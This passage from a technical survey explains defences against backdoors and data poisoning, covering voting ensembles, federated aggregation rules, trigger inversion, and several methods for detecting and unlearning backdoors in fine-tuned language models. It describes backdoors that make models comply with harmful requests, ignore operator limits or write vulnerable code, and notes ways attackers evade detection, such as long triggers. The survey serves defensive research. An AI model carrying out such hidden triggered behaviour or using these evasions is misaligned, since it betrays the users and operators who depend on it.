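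To reduce this computation, Wang and Feizi made the models narrower. The computation in most networks grows with the square of layer width, so dividing the width by √k keeps the total for k models roughly constant. Sixteen models at a quarter of the usual width took 2.9 hours to train in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-width model. Classifying the test images still took about six to eight times as long, partly because some layers don't shrink at the same rate.

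The loss of accuracy is a much bigger problem. A single model was right on 52.5 per cent of clean test images, a vote of three models on 35.9 per cent, and a vote of 16 on 18.3 per cent. One model trained on a sixteenth of the images scored 10.9 per cent, so voting recovered only some of the accuracy lost by training on less data. The loss was smaller on an easier version of the task, in which the system could name 100 candidate classes for each image. There, 16 models included the correct class 83 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for the single model.

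Wang and Feizi suggest estimating the largest workable number of models by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples one model needs to reach the desired accuracy. The defender can find how many examples a model needs by training a few models on small samples. The number of models limits the certificate. If one model needs 5,000 images, a set of 50,000 supports about ten models, and even a unanimous vote of ten survives at most five added images.

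Voting can still help against attacks that exceed the certificate, because one poisoned example is rarely enough to plant a backdoor in a model. Wang and Feizi put a black square in the middle of randomly chosen training images and gave those images a false label. The table shows attack success rates (%) for a 16-by-16-pixel square and for a single pixel. The certificate for 16 models covers at most eight added images, so every row exceeds it.

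| Poisoned images | Poisoning rate (per cent) | Large square, one model | Large square, 16 models | One pixel, one model | One pixel, 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.0025 | 70.3 | 22.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 95.0 | 83.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 384 | 0.03 | 98.3 | 97.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1,281 | 0.1 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 67.4 | 0.4 |
| 3,843 | 0.3 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 80.9 | 2.1 |

Splitting the data leaves the poisoning rate in each part about the same but reduces the number of poisoned images. With 3,843 poisoned images, each of the 16 models trains on about 240, which was too few for the models to learn to respond reliably to a single pixel. For the large square, about 24 per model were enough. With few poisoned examples, a model memorises those examples without learning to respond to the trigger on new images. Wang and Feizi call this effect, which helps the defender, "poisoning overfitting".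 If a trigger's success depended only on the poisoning rate, voting would not help beyond what the certificate guarantees.

Patch size therefore strongly affects how well the vote works beyond what the certificate covers, although it does not affect the certificate itself. Some of the benefit against the single pixel may also come from the narrow models learning everything less well, as their clean accuracy suggests. The large square defeated the vote at a poisoning rate of 0.03 per cent, far below the 1 per cent of the worked example.

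### Federated learning

In federated learning, participants train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends the current model w to n participants, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns an update u, which lists the changes to the weights. The server usually adds the average update:

w_new = w + (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_n) / n.

The vote certificate doesn't apply here, because every update goes into the same model. A malicious client also has more power than someone who only poisons data, since it can send any update. The server never sees the trigger or the poisoned examples, so a defender who knows the attack family can't filter the images or sum them over time on the server, and has to judge the updates instead.

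A norm limit caps the length of each update. If the limit is 1, the server shortens any longer update to length 1 and keeps its direction. With 20 clients, each can move the average by at most 1/20, or 0.05, per round. A client that pushes in the same direction for 40 rounds could still move the model by 2 unless honest updates counteract this. The server can lower the limit, but this also slows the honest clients' training.

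Median-type rules replace the average with a summary that extreme values affect less. Suppose nine honest clients send updates that raise a weight by 0.1 and a malicious client sends one that raises it by 5. The average increase is 0.59, but the median is still 0.1. The simplest rule takes the median separately for every weight. Median-of-means puts the clients into random groups, averages the updates in each group, and takes the median of those averages.

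Real clients have different data, so honest updates differ and leave some room for manipulation. If five honest values are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the median is 0.2. Two malicious clients with high values raise it to 0.3, which is still a value that an honest client sent. In a large network, the attacker can shift many weights this way. Moving each of ten million weights by 0.001 moves the model a Euclidean distance of about 3.2.

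### Learning the weights from simulated attacks

In *Robust Federated Learning with Attack-Adaptive Aggregation*, Wan and Chen (2021) have the server train a small neural network to tell malicious updates from honest ones. The server uses its own test data to simulate federated learning under attack, which produces updates already labelled as malicious or honest for training.

When the real training begins, the server takes the median of every weight as a first estimate. The network then gives each update a score s between −1 and 1 for how well it matches the estimate, and the server calculates that update's share of a new average:

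share of client i = e^(10·s_i) / ( e^(10·s_1) + … + e^(10·s_n) ).

The server ignores any client whose share is less than half of an equal share. It can then repeat the process with the new average as its estimate. Suppose six honest clients out of ten score 1 and four malicious ones score 0.9. Each malicious client's share is 4.9 per cent, below the cut-off of 5 per cent, so the server ignores them. If they scored 0.95 instead, each would keep a 7.2 per cent share, and together they would control more than a quarter of the average.

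Wan and Chen tested the method on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, one to four of them malicious. They trained one version on simulated backdoor attacks, another on attacks in which malicious clients reverse the sign of their updates to ruin the model's accuracy, and a third on both. All the figures below are success rates of backdoor attacks, in per cent.

| Defence | Average over one to four malicious clients | Four malicious clients |
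|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 79.1 | 91.0 |
| Median of every weight | 72.9 | 90.2 |
| Learned, from backdoors | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| Learned, from reversed updates | 15.6 | 34.2 |
| Learned, from both | 16.7 | 38.0 |

The version trained only on reversed updates, without any backdoors, kept the attack success rate at about 10 per cent or less with up to three malicious clients. Wan and Chen explain that reversing an update changes every weight, so the network learned to check all of them, including those that a backdoor uses. Training on both types of attack gave slightly worse results, so simulating more attacks doesn't necessarily improve the defence.

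Wan and Chen also tested the defence after changing the trigger's hidden parameters. They trained the network on a single trigger, twelve bright red pixels in the top left corner, then moved the pattern or widened its gaps. The defence still worked against one or two malicious clients but not reliably against three or four. When several clients share an unfamiliar change, the network may fail to distinguish it from ordinary variation in the data. Wan and Chen recommend simulating attacks with different parameters. The attackers in their tests also used fixed methods that did not adapt to the learned scores.

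### Hammer and Anvil

*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, September 2025) tests federated defences against adaptive attackers. The attacker knows the defence and all its settings, sees every honest update before sending its own, and controls up to eight of 20 clients.

Fenaux and colleagues classify defences by the size of the malicious change they can stop. Let δ be the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one.

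- The "anvil" contains rules that limit or reject unusual updates, such as norm limits, medians and outlier detectors. These work when δ is large, because the malicious updates then stand out or hit the limit.
- The "hammer" contains methods that remove a backdoor after the server has combined the updates, usually by fine-tuning on clean data. These work when δ is small, because a weak backdoor disappears before the fine-tuning ruins the model.

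Suppose an anvil stops everything above δ₁ and a hammer removes everything below δ₂. If δ₂ is smaller than δ₁, an attacker can aim for the gap between them. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pair of defences leaves no gap, with δ₂ at least as large as δ₁.

They designed attacks on 13 existing or new defences and tested the attacks against seven of them, using CIFAR-10. They count an attack as successful if it works on more than half of triggered inputs. All seven defences failed against one to four malicious clients. They then combined six of these defences with the seventh, a form of fine-tuning that limits the size of each training step and uses 2,000 clean images, 4 per cent of the training set.

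| Defence | Malicious clients needed, alone | Malicious clients needed, with fine-tuning | Attack success rate, with fine-tuning (per cent) | Clean accuracy, with fine-tuning (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm limit | 1 | 4 | 68 | 84 |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 2 | 85 | 79 |
| Median-of-means, repeated | 2 | 2 | 94 | 81 |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 27 | 76 |
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 14 | 75 |
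| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 36 | 80 |
| Fine-tuning alone | 1 | – | – | – |

Krum selects the update closest to its neighbours. FLAME groups updates by direction, limits their length and adds noise. Multi-Metrics scores clients by several measures of distance and keeps the least unusual 30 per cent. All three withstood eight malicious clients when combined with fine-tuning. They also did so when clients had very different data and in a test on MNIST.

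Fenaux and colleagues call these combinations "undefeated", but the label depends on the threshold of 50 per cent. An attack that works on 36 per cent of triggered inputs would be a serious problem for a system that reads road signs. Four older attacks that are not adapted to the defence mostly worked on only 3 to 4 per cent against the same combinations, so knowing the defence still helped the attacker considerably. Clean accuracy was also 5 to 10 points lower than for an undefended model with the same number of malicious clients.

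The classification predicts that combining a defence from each class will work better than using either alone, but not which pairs will succeed. Adding fine-tuning to median-of-means did not increase the number of malicious clients needed for a successful attack. The theory also treats δ as the only property that matters. On that basis, Fenaux and colleagues argue that the best attack on an anvil is also the best attack on its combination with a hammer. But two backdoors at the same distance from the honest updates might differ in how well they survive fine-tuning, and an attacker could search for the more durable one.

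The server could also go back to voting. If each of the 20 clients trained a separate model, eight malicious clients would control exactly eight votes, whatever they sent. The twelve honest models would never train on poisoned data, so nine correct votes from them would decide the result even on triggered inputs, as long as the trigger alone didn't make them misclassify. Accuracy would fall, because each model would be trained on about 2,500 images instead of 50,000.

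### Training language models without a server

Some organisations fine-tune a language model together without a central server. Each organisation, or node, trains an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights added to a fixed model. The node sends its adapter to its neighbours in the network and averages their adapters with its own, so a backdoor can spread from neighbour to neighbour.

Pan and Tang (2026), in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, model this spread like an epidemic. In each round, a node takes in part of its neighbours' backdoor strength, while training on clean data removes a fraction λ of it. If the attacker adds strength u per round, a node d steps away can eventually reach at most

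u · (1 − λ)^d / λ.

With λ = 0.1, this limit is 9u for a direct neighbour and about 7.3u three steps away. Small contributions can add up to much more than any one of them, which is also why a cap on each update doesn't cap the whole attack. Pan and Tang acknowledge that real networks forget in a more complicated way.

Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, measured how a backdoor spread among 16 nodes with three neighbours each. One attacker trained its adapter to refuse any request that contained a secret word. In one test, the attack success rate among honest nodes stayed near normal for twelve rounds, then rose sharply, reaching 78 per cent at the worst-affected node by round 24. A node that waits for visible symptoms may therefore act too late. Pan and Tang report that attacks on transformers, the kind of network behind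 language models, grow smoothly, so the late, sharp rise may depend on the task.

The defence that Biswas and colleagues propose, Chorus, lets the neighbours that receive an adapter test it together. They use two tests:

- Each receiver shows the adapter a few examples, including one that refuses a request containing an odd word of the receiver's choice. It then sends new requests with the same word. A backdoored adapter copies the refusal more readily than a clean one. If most receivers see refusals in over 25 per cent of their tests, they reject the adapter.
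- The receivers also collect phrases that the adapter seems to have memorised. They measure how much more likely each phrase becomes when it appears in an example, and compare this with the effect on their own adapters. A clean adapter becomes much more likely to produce the phrase, but a backdoored one barely changes because it already knew it.

These votes decide whether to accept an update, whereas the votes in Deep Partition Aggregation decide the label of an input. Votes on updates require an honest majority among each node's neighbours, so a node with three neighbours can tolerate at most one attacker among them.

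Across two language models and two datasets, Chorus rejected every backdoored adapter and at most 4.7 per cent of honest ones. It cut the average attack success rate among the attacker's neighbours from between 48 and 63 per cent to at most 2.2 per cent. In the setting where Biswas and colleagues tried each test alone, the first missed about 10 per cent of backdoored adapters and the second about 8 per cent. The first test missed that many even though the receivers voted, so they probably tend to miss the same adapters.

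Biswas and colleagues compared Chorus with AlignIns, which looks for adapters whose weights change in unusual directions. AlignIns is one of the defences that Fenaux and colleagues designed an attack for but did not test. It rejected more than a third of honest adapters and missed up to a quarter of the attacker's. The comparison is somewhat harsh on AlignIns, because in this version each node rejects one adapter per round and has only three neighbours.

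The defender doesn't need to know the secret word or the exact refusal to use Chorus, but both tests look for refusals. The defender therefore has to know the family of behaviours, and a backdoor that made the model recommend a certain product might pass. The tests also made training three to four times slower, mainly because the receivers have to generate a lot of text to find memorised phrases.

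## Retraining against estimated or simulated triggers

Defenders can use voting to weaken an attack without looking for its trigger. If they know the attack family, they can also search it for triggers that fool the model, add those triggers to correctly labelled inputs, and train the model to still give the right answers. This method suits someone who receives a finished model, because they can run the model as often as they like.

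### The worst trigger in the family

Let f_w be a model with weights w, and let L be a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct label. The defender wants the weights that solve

min over w of { max over τ ∈ Θ of E[ L( f_w(T(x; τ)), y ) ] },

where E is the average over clean examples (x, y). The inner maximum picks the trigger that does the most damage to the current model, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to limit that damage. Defenders usually alternate between the two steps and mix in clean inputs, so that the model stays accurate when there is no trigger.

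The defender can search Θ for the worst trigger without knowing the attacker's parameters. If the worst trigger causes an average loss of 0.1, any trigger the attacker chose from Θ causes an average loss of at most 0.1. The defender needs only T, Θ and a search that finds the worst trigger.

Defenders usually can't try every possible trigger, since even a 3-by-3 colour patch has about 10^65 possible colourings. They use gradients instead. They calculate how a small change in each trigger value would affect the model's output, move all the values a little in the most damaging direction, and repeat. This is fast, but the trigger it finds may not be the most damaging one.

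Suppose the attacker's patch causes a loss of 6, and the defender's search stops at a different patch that causes a loss of 5. Retraining on the second patch cuts its loss to 0.1. If the attacker's patch works through other parts of the network, its loss may still be 5.8, but the defender can measure only the patch they found and will think the repair succeeded. Searching again after retraining may find the real trigger, but some backdoors provably defeat every efficient search.

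Defenders also have to decide whether the search may choose a different trigger for each input. Most backdoors use one trigger for all inputs, as in the formula. Allowing a separate trigger for each input covers more attacks, but makes training harder and tends to reduce clean accuracy more.

### Neural Cleanse

The best-known search for image triggers dates from 2019, when Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, showed how to find and remove a backdoor using only the finished model and some clean, correctly labelled images. They write a triggered image as

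x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.

This is close to the formula that Xu and colleagues use for patches and blends, with Δ as the pattern. Here, however, the mask m also sets the transparency: its value at each pixel, between 0 and 1, is the share of the original that the pattern covers. For each label y_t in turn, the defender solves

min over m and Δ of { E[ L( f(x′), y_t ) ] + λ·|m| },

where |m| is the sum of all the mask values. The first term pushes the images towards the label y_t, and the second keeps the mask small. Wang and colleagues adjusted the weight λ during the search so that the pattern still changed the answer on more than 99 per cent of the images.

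With a large enough mask, a defender can make almost any model give any label. A backdoor provides a shortcut to its target label, so that label should need a much smaller mask than the others. Suppose a model has ten labels, and the values in their masks sum to 12, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120 respectively. The median is 97.5, and the median distance from it is 12.5. Wang and colleagues multiply this distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives a unit of 18.5. They flag any label more than two units below the median, so they would flag the first label, which is 85.5 below the median, or 4.6 units.

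They tried this on six backdoored models. Four had been trained on poisoned data in which the trigger was a white square covering about 1 per cent of the image. The other two, which recognise faces, came from the Trojan attack, in which the attacker designs the trigger to strongly activate particular neurons. The test flagged the target label in all six and nothing in the matching clean models. It also wrongly flagged 23 other labels in a model that recognises 1,283 people.

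To remove the backdoor, they took a tenth of the clean training images (all of them for the smallest dataset), added the recovered trigger to a fifth of these without changing the labels, and fine-tuned the model for one pass. They also tried the same repair with the attacker's real trigger and with clean images alone. The table gives attack success rates as percentages.

| Model | Before | Recovered trigger | Real trigger | Clean images only |
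|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 93.4 |
| German traffic signs | 97.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 95.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.2 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 95.1 |
| Faces, 65 people | 97.0 | 6.1 | 1.4 | 93.3 |
| Trojan attack, square | 99.9 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 10.9 |
| Trojan attack, watermark | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Knowing the secret trigger would have lowered the attack success rate by at most another seven points. Clean accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points and rose on the two Trojan models. Fine-tuning without a trigger had almost no effect on the first four models, so the estimated trigger accounts for nearly all of the improvement there.

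### When the estimate is wrong

A recovered trigger doesn't have to look like the original. In the four models with white squares, the search found the trigger's location, but the recovered shape was often smaller and had different colours. In the Trojan models, it found patterns that were in a different place and 6 to 11 times smaller than the original triggers. These patterns still caused misclassification because many patterns could activate the same backdoor.

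This mismatch matters when the repair depends on the recovered trigger. Wang and colleagues also tried pruning, or switching off, the neurons that respond most strongly to that trigger. On the Trojan model with the square, pruning 30 per cent of the neurons in one layer cut the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1 per cent, but the real trigger still worked 87.3 per cent of the time. Retraining did much better on the same model, but the last column of the table shows that retraining on clean images alone would have removed most of that backdoor.

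The method presupposes a family of small patterns that look the same and sit in the same place on every image. Several hidden parameters can break it:

- **Size.** On the traffic signs, squares larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, needed masks as large as those for innocent labels.
- **Number of targets.** With separate triggers for more than 8 of the 43 signs, no single label stood out any more. The search still recovered a trigger for each infected label, and retraining against all of them at once cut the average success rate to 2.8 per cent.
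- **Number of triggers.** When nine squares in different places all led to the same label, one search found only one of them. Three rounds of searching and retraining brought all nine below 5 per cent.
- **Affected classes.** If the trigger works only on images of one class, the defender has to search every pair of classes. For 43 signs that means 1,806 searches instead of 43.

The formula can express blended patterns, because the mask may take values between 0 and 1, but a test that looks for small masks could well miss them. An overlay blended into a 32-by-32 image at 20 per cent opacity has a mask value of 0.2 at all 1,024 pixels. These values add up to about 205, slightly more than the total for a solid 14-by-14 square. The formula cannot express timing triggers, which is why the spatial version of Neural Cleanse mostly missed them in the tests by Riaño and colleagues.

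### Searching through a smoothed classifier

Neural Cleanse needs a set of clean images, because a pattern that has to work on many images is more likely to be the trigger. With a single image, a gradient search tends to find adversarial noise, a faint change that makes the network misclassify that image but is unrelated to the backdoor.

Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, get around this by smoothing the classifier before they search. Their method, SmoothInv, uses the same idea as randomised smoothing but does not calculate a certificate. It averages the model's class probabilities F over N noisy copies of the image:

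G(x) = ( F(x + δ_1) + … + F(x + δ_N) ) / N.

The search then starts from the unchanged image and looks for an added pattern p, with norm at most ε, that makes the target label as likely as possible under G. The random noise mostly masks adversarial noise, but a learned trigger often survives it, so following the smoothed model's gradients leads towards the trigger. The defender finds the target label by running the search for every label and checking which of the resulting patterns also works on other images.

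Sun and Kolter tested four backdoored models, giving each method the target label and one clean image at a time. The table shows how often each recovered pattern worked, as a percentage.

| Attacker's trigger | Real trigger | SmoothInv | Same search, no smoothing | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon on an object | 100 | 88 | 36 | 12 |
| Square in a random place | 54 | 88 | 54 | 16 |
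| Nine pixels | 99 | 99.5 | 84 | 0 |
| One pixel | 80 | 99.5 | 85 | 0 |

The comparison disadvantages Neural Cleanse, which expects many images. It also favors SmoothInv, because Sun and Kolter tried eight combinations of noise level and size limit for each image and kept the best. Still, the gap between the third and fourth columns shows that smoothing helped, most of all with the polygon. Sun and Kolter used 40 noisy copies and 400 search steps, and later found that ten copies are usually enough.

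Three of the recovered patterns worked more often than the attacker's own trigger, though with nine pixels the difference was tiny. They exploit the backdoor but are not copies of the trigger. Sun and Kolter measured how well the patterns fool the model, but not whether retraining against them removes the backdoor.

Sun and Kolter say their method does not work on triggers that warp the image, adaptive imperceptible perturbations, or Instagram-style photo filters. They think this is probably because the search adds a pattern of limited Euclidean length, which suits patches. A warp moves existing pixels, so it changes each image differently, and no single added pattern can reproduce it. A defender who expects warping would have to search over warps instead. Sun and Kolter suggest something similar for filters, using a small neural network to represent the unknown filter. The search therefore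 requires knowing the attack family.

*Authority Backdoor* (2025) reverses the roles of attacker and defender. A model's owner installs a backdoor so that the model works properly only on inputs that carry a secret trigger. An outsider who knows that the trigger exists, but not its pattern, size or location, is in the same position as a defender who knows only the attack family. The outsider can find a working trigger by search unless the owner adds smoothing. In SmoothInv, by contrast, the searcher applies the smoothing, and it helps the search.

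### Training against every small change

A trainer with only suspect data can't run Neural Cleanse as described, because it needs images with reliable labels. Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, have such a trainer prepare for every small change to an image instead of a specific kind of trigger. Their method, A-ABL, relies on adversarial training:

min over w of E[ max over δ of L( f_w(x + δ), y ) ],

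where δ may change each pixel value by at most 8 of the 256 levels. The search picks a separate δ for every image. The average runs over the suspect examples, which keep the labels they came with, including the false ones.

On its own this removes only faint triggers. The worst small change disturbs a faint overlay enough to break its link with the target label. A bright patch remains perfectly visible, so the training in effect teaches the model to recognise the patch under all kinds of interference. Zhao and Wressnegger therefore filter the data first:

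1. Train an ordinary model on all the data for 20 passes.
2. For each training image, look for a change of at most 2 levels per pixel value that makes the model abandon the image's label. Most clean images give way. Images with a bright patch usually resist, because the patch outweighs everything else.
3. Discard the images that resist. An automatic threshold decides how many, so the trainer does not have to guess the poisoning rate.
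4. Train a new model from scratch on the rest, using adversarial training.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 10 per cent. The last three columns give attack success rates. All figures are percentages.

| Trigger | Poisoned share after filtering | Filtering, ordinary training | Adversarial training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 0.13 | 4.5 | 100 | 1.3 |
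| Pattern that varies by image | 0.32 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 6.9 |
| Faint overlay | 10.0 | 99.9 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Faint pattern that varies by image | 10.5 | 100 | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| Warping | 11.5 | 98.6 | 3.6 | 3.3 |

Filtering removes nearly all the patches but almost none of the faint triggers, which adversarial training then suppresses. In the second row, the poisoned images that remained after filtering (0.32 per cent, or only about 130 images) were enough for an ordinary model to learn the backdoor almost perfectly, so a trainer can't stop after filtering.

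Zhao and Wressnegger assume no prior knowledge of the attack, but their method relies on each trigger being either strong enough for the filter to catch or weak enough for small changes to disrupt. All seven attacks they tried fell into one of these groups, and the average attack success rate was at most 3 per cent on each of three datasets. When they raised the poisoning rate to 20 per cent, warping was the hardest attack to stop. It succeeded 14.3 per cent of the time, partly because it also adds two altered decoy images for each poisoned one, so 60 per cent of the data was corrupt.

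The main drawback is lower accuracy on clean images, which averaged 83 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 93 to 94 per cent for ordinary training on the same filtered data. But the model also resists small adversarial changes unrelated to backdoors, correctly classifying about 47 per cent of images under such an attack.

### Training a language model to output its own trigger

Text triggers are harder to search for because words have no in-between values for a gradient search to use. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, use the poisoned model itself to propose triggers. They assume the defender knows what the backdoor makes the model do, such as comply with harmful requests, but not what activates it. They also assume the defender has the fine-tuning data but doesn't know which examples are poisoned.

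A model that has learned to misbehave after a trigger usually can't name the trigger when asked what causes it to misbehave. The first step is therefore to add a reversed copy of every training example, in which the model is given the response and has to produce the prompt. With this step alone, even the best of 200 guesses per prompt barely overlapped with the real trigger.

The second step is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good guesses. The defender shows the model a harmful request without a trigger and asks it to propose one. They attach the proposal to ten harmful requests, run a frozen copy of the poisoned model on them, and use another language model to judge the answers. If the proposal works on a share a of the requests, the reward is

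a·(1 + ℓ)/2,

where ℓ is 1 for a single token (a word or piece of a word), falls to about 0.5 at 20 tokens, and then drops quickly towards zero. In one run, where the trigger was the word "SUDO", an early wrong guess earned 0.09. A later guess that contained the word and some gibberish earned 0.83, and the exact trigger earned 0.975.

Correct guesses are so rare at first that the model may not learn from them. Shen and colleagues therefore store promising guesses and reuse them in later steps. In a test without this store, the right trigger came up 13 times, but the reward stayed around 0.3.

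The last step is to unlearn the backdoor. The defender adds the five best guesses at the trigger to harmful requests, pairs these requests with safe answers, and retrains the model on the original data mixed with about 1,000 of these examples. Shen and colleagues compared this with unlearning triggers found by a gradient search over text. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for the backdoor that produces vulnerable code and Llama-3.1-8B for the rest. The figures are attack success rates, in per cent.

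| What the backdoor does | Before | After, model's own guesses | After, gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 79 | 5 | 74 |
| The same, from a clean-label attack | 67 | 5 | 49 |
| Ignores the operator's limits on topics | 85 | 5 | 70 |
| Produces gibberish | 100 | 4.5 | 100 |
| Writes vulnerable code | 54 | 0 | 36 |

As the last column shows, when a search misses the real trigger, the model unlearns the wrong text and the backdoor survives. The search does not have to find the exact trigger, though. The gibberish trigger was a character repeated ten times, and the model's best guess repeated it only five times.

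General knowledge scores hardly changed, but scores on a test of appropriate responses to safe and unsafe requests fell 16 points for the clean-label attack and 10 for the one that ignores topic limits. The training is also much more resource-intensive than traditional defences.

The reward also includes an assumption about a hidden parameter, the trigger's length. A 30-token trigger that worked on nine of ten requests would receive a reward of only 0.45, and the store accepts only triggers with rewards above 0.5. An attacker might therefore escape notice just by using a long trigger. The longest trigger in these tests was ten repeated characters.

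### Planting a dummy backdoor and removing it

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* avoids searching for the attacker's trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor that has the same effect as the suspected one but uses a trigger the defender chose, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. If both backdoors rely on the same internal mechanism, disabling one should disable the other.

There is some evidence that triggers of the same type change a model's internal activity in similar ways. Researchers measured the change each trigger caused and scored how closely the directions of these changes matched, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same type scored between 0.8 and 1, and triggers of different types scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The scores may be high partly because the triggers lead to similar answers.

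In the main tests, the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. The defender first fine-tuned the model on 200 harmful requests containing the word "BadMagic", each with a harmful answer, along with ordinary harmful requests that the model should refuse. The defender then fine-tuned it on 200 requests containing the same word, each answered with a refusal. The table shows how the unknown backdoor's success rate changed, in per cent, when the defender received a finished model.

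| Model | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 → 1 | 93 → 7 | 78 → 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85 → 1 | 88 → 3 | 75 → 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 78 → 0 | 87 → 1 | 55 → 0 |

Planting the dummy during the original fine-tuning had similar results, with attack success rates falling from 52–90 per cent to at most 3 per cent. The dummy seems to matter, because when the researchers fine-tuned the Llama model on refusals without planting one, the three attacks still succeeded 58, 88 and 24 per cent of the time.

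A single made-up word can stand in for a trigger that is a writing style or a sentence structure. In terms of the opening formula, the defender replaces the maximum over all triggers with one example, which works because the backdoors share the same effect. Wan and Chen's defence for federated training was also learned from one simulated trigger, but it became unreliable when several clients used a modified version of that trigger.

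The dummy's effect therefore has to match the attacker's. A dummy that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove a backdoor for harmful requests. A defender who does not know what the attacker wants could plant several dummies with different effects, though this would take more training and might damage the model.

The measurements are also fairly coarse. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no standard refusal phrase, and they measured each success rate on 99 requests. When the recipient applied the defence, a general helpfulness score stayed about the same for Llama and Qwen but fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10 for Mistral. That score might not reflect new refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

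### Reading a trigger from the weights

All these searches run the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a method that reads only the suspect model's weights. The defender needs the original model that the suspect was fine-tuned from and at least five clean fine-tuned versions of that original.

The defender subtracts the original weights from the suspect model's weights. For each token in the vocabulary, they then calculate a score for how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on that token. If the model has learned to respond to a trigger word, that word should have an unusually high score. But the raw scores are nearly useless, because fine-tuning strengthens much the same directions regardless of the task. The scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

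The defender therefore compares each token with its own scores in the clean models:

z = (score in the suspect − average score in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models.

Suppose one token scores 6 in the suspect model and averages 5.8 in the clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Another scores only 3 in the suspect model, but averages 2 in the clean models with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their z-scores are 0.4 and 5, so the second token is the stronger trigger candidate. In one test where the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

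The test backdoors made the models agree with a user's wrong suggestion, and the author finalized the procedure before building them. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two language models, the top candidate was part of the trigger. Using the method does not require knowing what the backdoor does, but it looks for particular tokens, so it has no obvious way to find a trigger such as Shakespearean style. The models were small, with at most about a billion parameters, and the task was artificial.

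Finding the token does not remove the backdoor. The attack still succeeded 97 per cent of the time after the author restored the original value of every weight the method had read. A defender would have to work out the rest of the phrase by testing likely completions, then retrain the model against it. The author also designed attacks against the method, two of which defeated it without weakening the backdoor.

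## What the defender cannot find out, and removal without detection

A search for the trigger can fail because the defender looked in the wrong family or stopped too early, and a better search might fix that. It would not fix other failures. A poisoned dataset can be identical to one that arose naturally, a model's weights can contain a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect, and even a defender who has the triggered input may be unable to work out what the model should have answered. However, a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor that nobody can detect.

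### When a trigger is also a natural feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, planted a backdoor in an ImageNet classifier by pasting computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in the training set. The trained model then tended to answer "cat" when a hat appeared in a photograph of something else. Yet every poisoned image showed a fairly plausible scene, a cat in a hat, and kept its correct label.

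Two defenders could receive exactly this dataset, one from an attacker who pasted in the hats and the other from a website whose users like to dress up their cats. Because the files are identical, any detector gives both defenders the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. More computing power doesn't help, because the defenders need information that the dataset doesn't contain, such as how often cats really wear hats.

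An attacker may not need to alter the training data. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a ball to a photograph of something else can make a model classify it as a tennis ball. Khaddaj and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that deer antlers work the same way on CIFAR-10.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched for natural backdoors in 56 downloaded models that had been trained normally on clean data. They looked for triggers of the same general forms as those in 20 published attacks and found 315, with at least one in every model. One was a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels that made a standard ImageNet network give the same wrong answer on 94 per cent of the 224-by-224-pixel validation images. In a model that rates film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the rating of 90 per cent of test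 reviews.

A defender who knows the attack family can therefore search the right family, find a patch that works, and still not know whether an attacker planted it. This may not matter to someone who plans to retrain anyway. Tao and colleagues report that retraining removed the vulnerabilities they studied and reduced accuracy by less than 2 per cent.

### What each defence assumes

Many defenders treat poisoned examples as outliers, an idea from robust statistics. Methods in that field have guarantees because they assume the clean data follow a known kind of distribution, such as a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must rely on some assumption about the clean data or the attack, stated or not, and they sort existing defences by their assumptions.

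| Assumption | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples look unusual in the network's internal activity | Spectral Signatures | The attacker makes them blend in |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small size | Neural Cleanse | The trigger is a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean data | A 2021 method by Jin and colleagues | A clean-label attack adds useful examples |
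| The natural features that matter appear in more examples than the attacker can alter | Deep Partition Aggregation | Accuracy depends on rare features |

The last row shows why splitting photographs among many models reduced accuracy so much. If only 20 training images show a certain kind of bird and the images are split among 50 models, most of the models are trained on none of them.

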